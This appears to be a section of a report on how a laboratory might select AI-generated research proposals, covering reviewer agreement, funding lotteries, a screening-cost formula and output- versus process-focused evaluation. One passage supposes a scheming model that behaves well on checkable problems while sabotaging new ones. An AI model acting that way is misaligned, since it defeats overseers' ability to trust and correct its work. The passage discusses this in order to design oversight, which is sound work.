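Reviewers seem better at rejecting weak applications than at choosing among strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* applied a hypothetical funding threshold to reviewers' scores. Pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top ones. The contrast depends partly on where the threshold lies. Two reviewers' scores were further apart on average for poor applications than for top ones, but both could still fall below the threshold.

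Some funders have responded by drawing lots. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) describes how the Academy awards its small research grants. Its Fellows reject applications below a quality threshold, and a lottery then decides which of the roughly 60 per cent that pass receive money. Since the trial began in 2022, the number of applicants has risen by about 70 per cent, and the share of awards going to researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage has risen from 11 to 17 per cent.

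The Academy doesn't yet know how the lottery affects the research itself, which is one reason it has extended the trial to 2028. *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025) describes a similar trial with money for improving research culture, in which participants worried about fairness, bluntness and a loss of quality.

A laboratory could copy the two stages by having a judge model remove proposals with serious faults, such as an experiment that can't test its hypothesis, and then choosing at random among the rest. The random draw is no more likely to pick a strong proposal than a weak one, but its errors are unrelated to the proposer's and the proposer can't influence it. It also doesn't favor model-written prose or familiar methods.

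A random draw tends to reproduce the proportions of the pool. If 196 of 200 proposals use self-distillation and four do something else, a draw of ten has a 19 per cent chance of including any of the four. The laboratory would do better to group the proposals by method and draw from each group.

### When does a shortlist pay for itself?

In TASTE, Baig and colleagues allowed each researcher two and a half hours to rate and discuss 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, one person's opinion of one proposal would cost $25, and nine opinions would cost $225.

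Whether this is worth paying depends on the cost of the test. Let *C* be the cost of screening one proposal and *T* the cost of testing it. As before, *b* is the share of proposals that are good, and *r* and *f* are the shares of good and bad ones that the selector passes. Without screening, the laboratory spends *T*/*b* for each good proposal it finds. With screening, it spends

(*C* + (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)*T*) / *br*

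Screening is therefore cheaper if

*C* < *T*(1 − *b*)(*r* − *f*)

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of proposals are good and that a researcher screening them passes 70 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad ones. Screening then lowers the cost of finding each good proposal only if screening a proposal costs less than 24 per cent as much as testing it.

| What the laboratory would run | Approximate cost | Most it should spend on screening each proposal |
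|---|---|---|
| A method in the August study | $10 | $2.40 |
| The same method at the April study's hourly cost | $35 | $8.40 |
| A four-month fellowship project, computing only | $60,000 | $14,400 |
| The same project with the fellow's stipend | $125,000 | $30,000 |

The $10 is a rough estimate. Five agents working for 48 hours would use $960 of model time, or $6.40 for each of 150 methods, and the half-hour of training should add a few dollars. Wen and colleagues' agents cost $22 an hour each, including compute, and at that rate each method would cost about $35. On either estimate, one researcher's opinion costs more than it saves.

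Anthropic's safety fellowship, by contrast, gives fellows about $15,000 a month for computing and a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States. Even nine opinions would cost less than half a per cent of the computing budget, so skipping them to save money would be a mistake.

The formula treats good proposals as interchangeable and assumes that the laboratory can always get more. A judge model costs so little that it might pay for itself even in the August study, but it would not be worth using if it rejected the only proposal to change how raters mark answers.

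The formula also assumes that the test distinguishes better methods from worse ones, which the August benchmarks did not do for power-seeking. When tests are cheap but imperfect, the laboratory should have its researchers study the winning method. Eight hours of a researcher's time costs $1,200, or $8 for each of the 150 methods tested. Eight hours may be enough for many methods, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' solutions than they would have needed to propose them.

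### Evaluating the output or the process

A laboratory can also examine the proposer instead of reading every proposal. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written an essay on automating alignment research, distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. If some professors write a string theory textbook, an output-focused evaluation of its accuracy checks what the book says, and a process-focused one looks at how the professors produced it. Most real evaluations do some of both.

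A laboratory has to pay to check each proposal, but it can examine a model once and apply what it learns to thousands of proposals. In the sycophancy project, the laboratory could give the proposing model old problems whose causes are known, including one caused by the human raters. If the model never suggests changing how the raters mark answers, the laboratory has found a gap in the model's coverage without reading any of the two hundred new proposals.

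This evidence is useful only if the model behaves similarly on new problems. Carlsmith describes process-focused evaluation as a question of how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. A scheming model could behave well on the old problems and sabotage the new ones, so the method depends on detecting or preventing scheming.

People already rely on this kind of evidence about one another. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper often has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get the right answer. Carlsmith observes that such evidence may be harder to get for an AI, so checks on its output may have to be stricter. A laboratory can't assume that the amount of review that works for its staff is enough for its AI agents.

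He also separates three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number go up" work, a clear measure such as a benchmark score shows progress. In ordinary empirical science, people have to interpret experiments, but they have a fairly good record at it. In conceptual research, such as devising an overall safety strategy, people can do little except think and argue, and their disagreements often last.

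Independent selectors are least reliable in conceptual research, but no easy test can replace them there. Carlsmith proposes automating empirical work first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating other research. He also mentions letting automated research continue while people read the results and step in only when they find a problem. That avoids the delay of approving each step, but it suits work where a mistake does little harm before somebody notices it.

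The table applies these distinctions to the sycophancy project and to the decision to release the assistant.

| How well can the laboratory measure the outcome? | An undetected error would cost little | An undetected error would cost a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Well: does the assistant give way on antibiotics? | Test every affordable proposal without a shortlist | Test widely, then check the winner with a held-out test from another source |
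| Partly: do users come away better informed? | Remove gross faults, then draw lots within each family of ideas | Have several people screen expensive projects, and have outsiders repeat the important results |
| Poorly: is the assistant safe enough to release? | Let one informed person decide, and review the decision later | Use people and methods with different weaknesses, and examine the proposer as well as its arguments |
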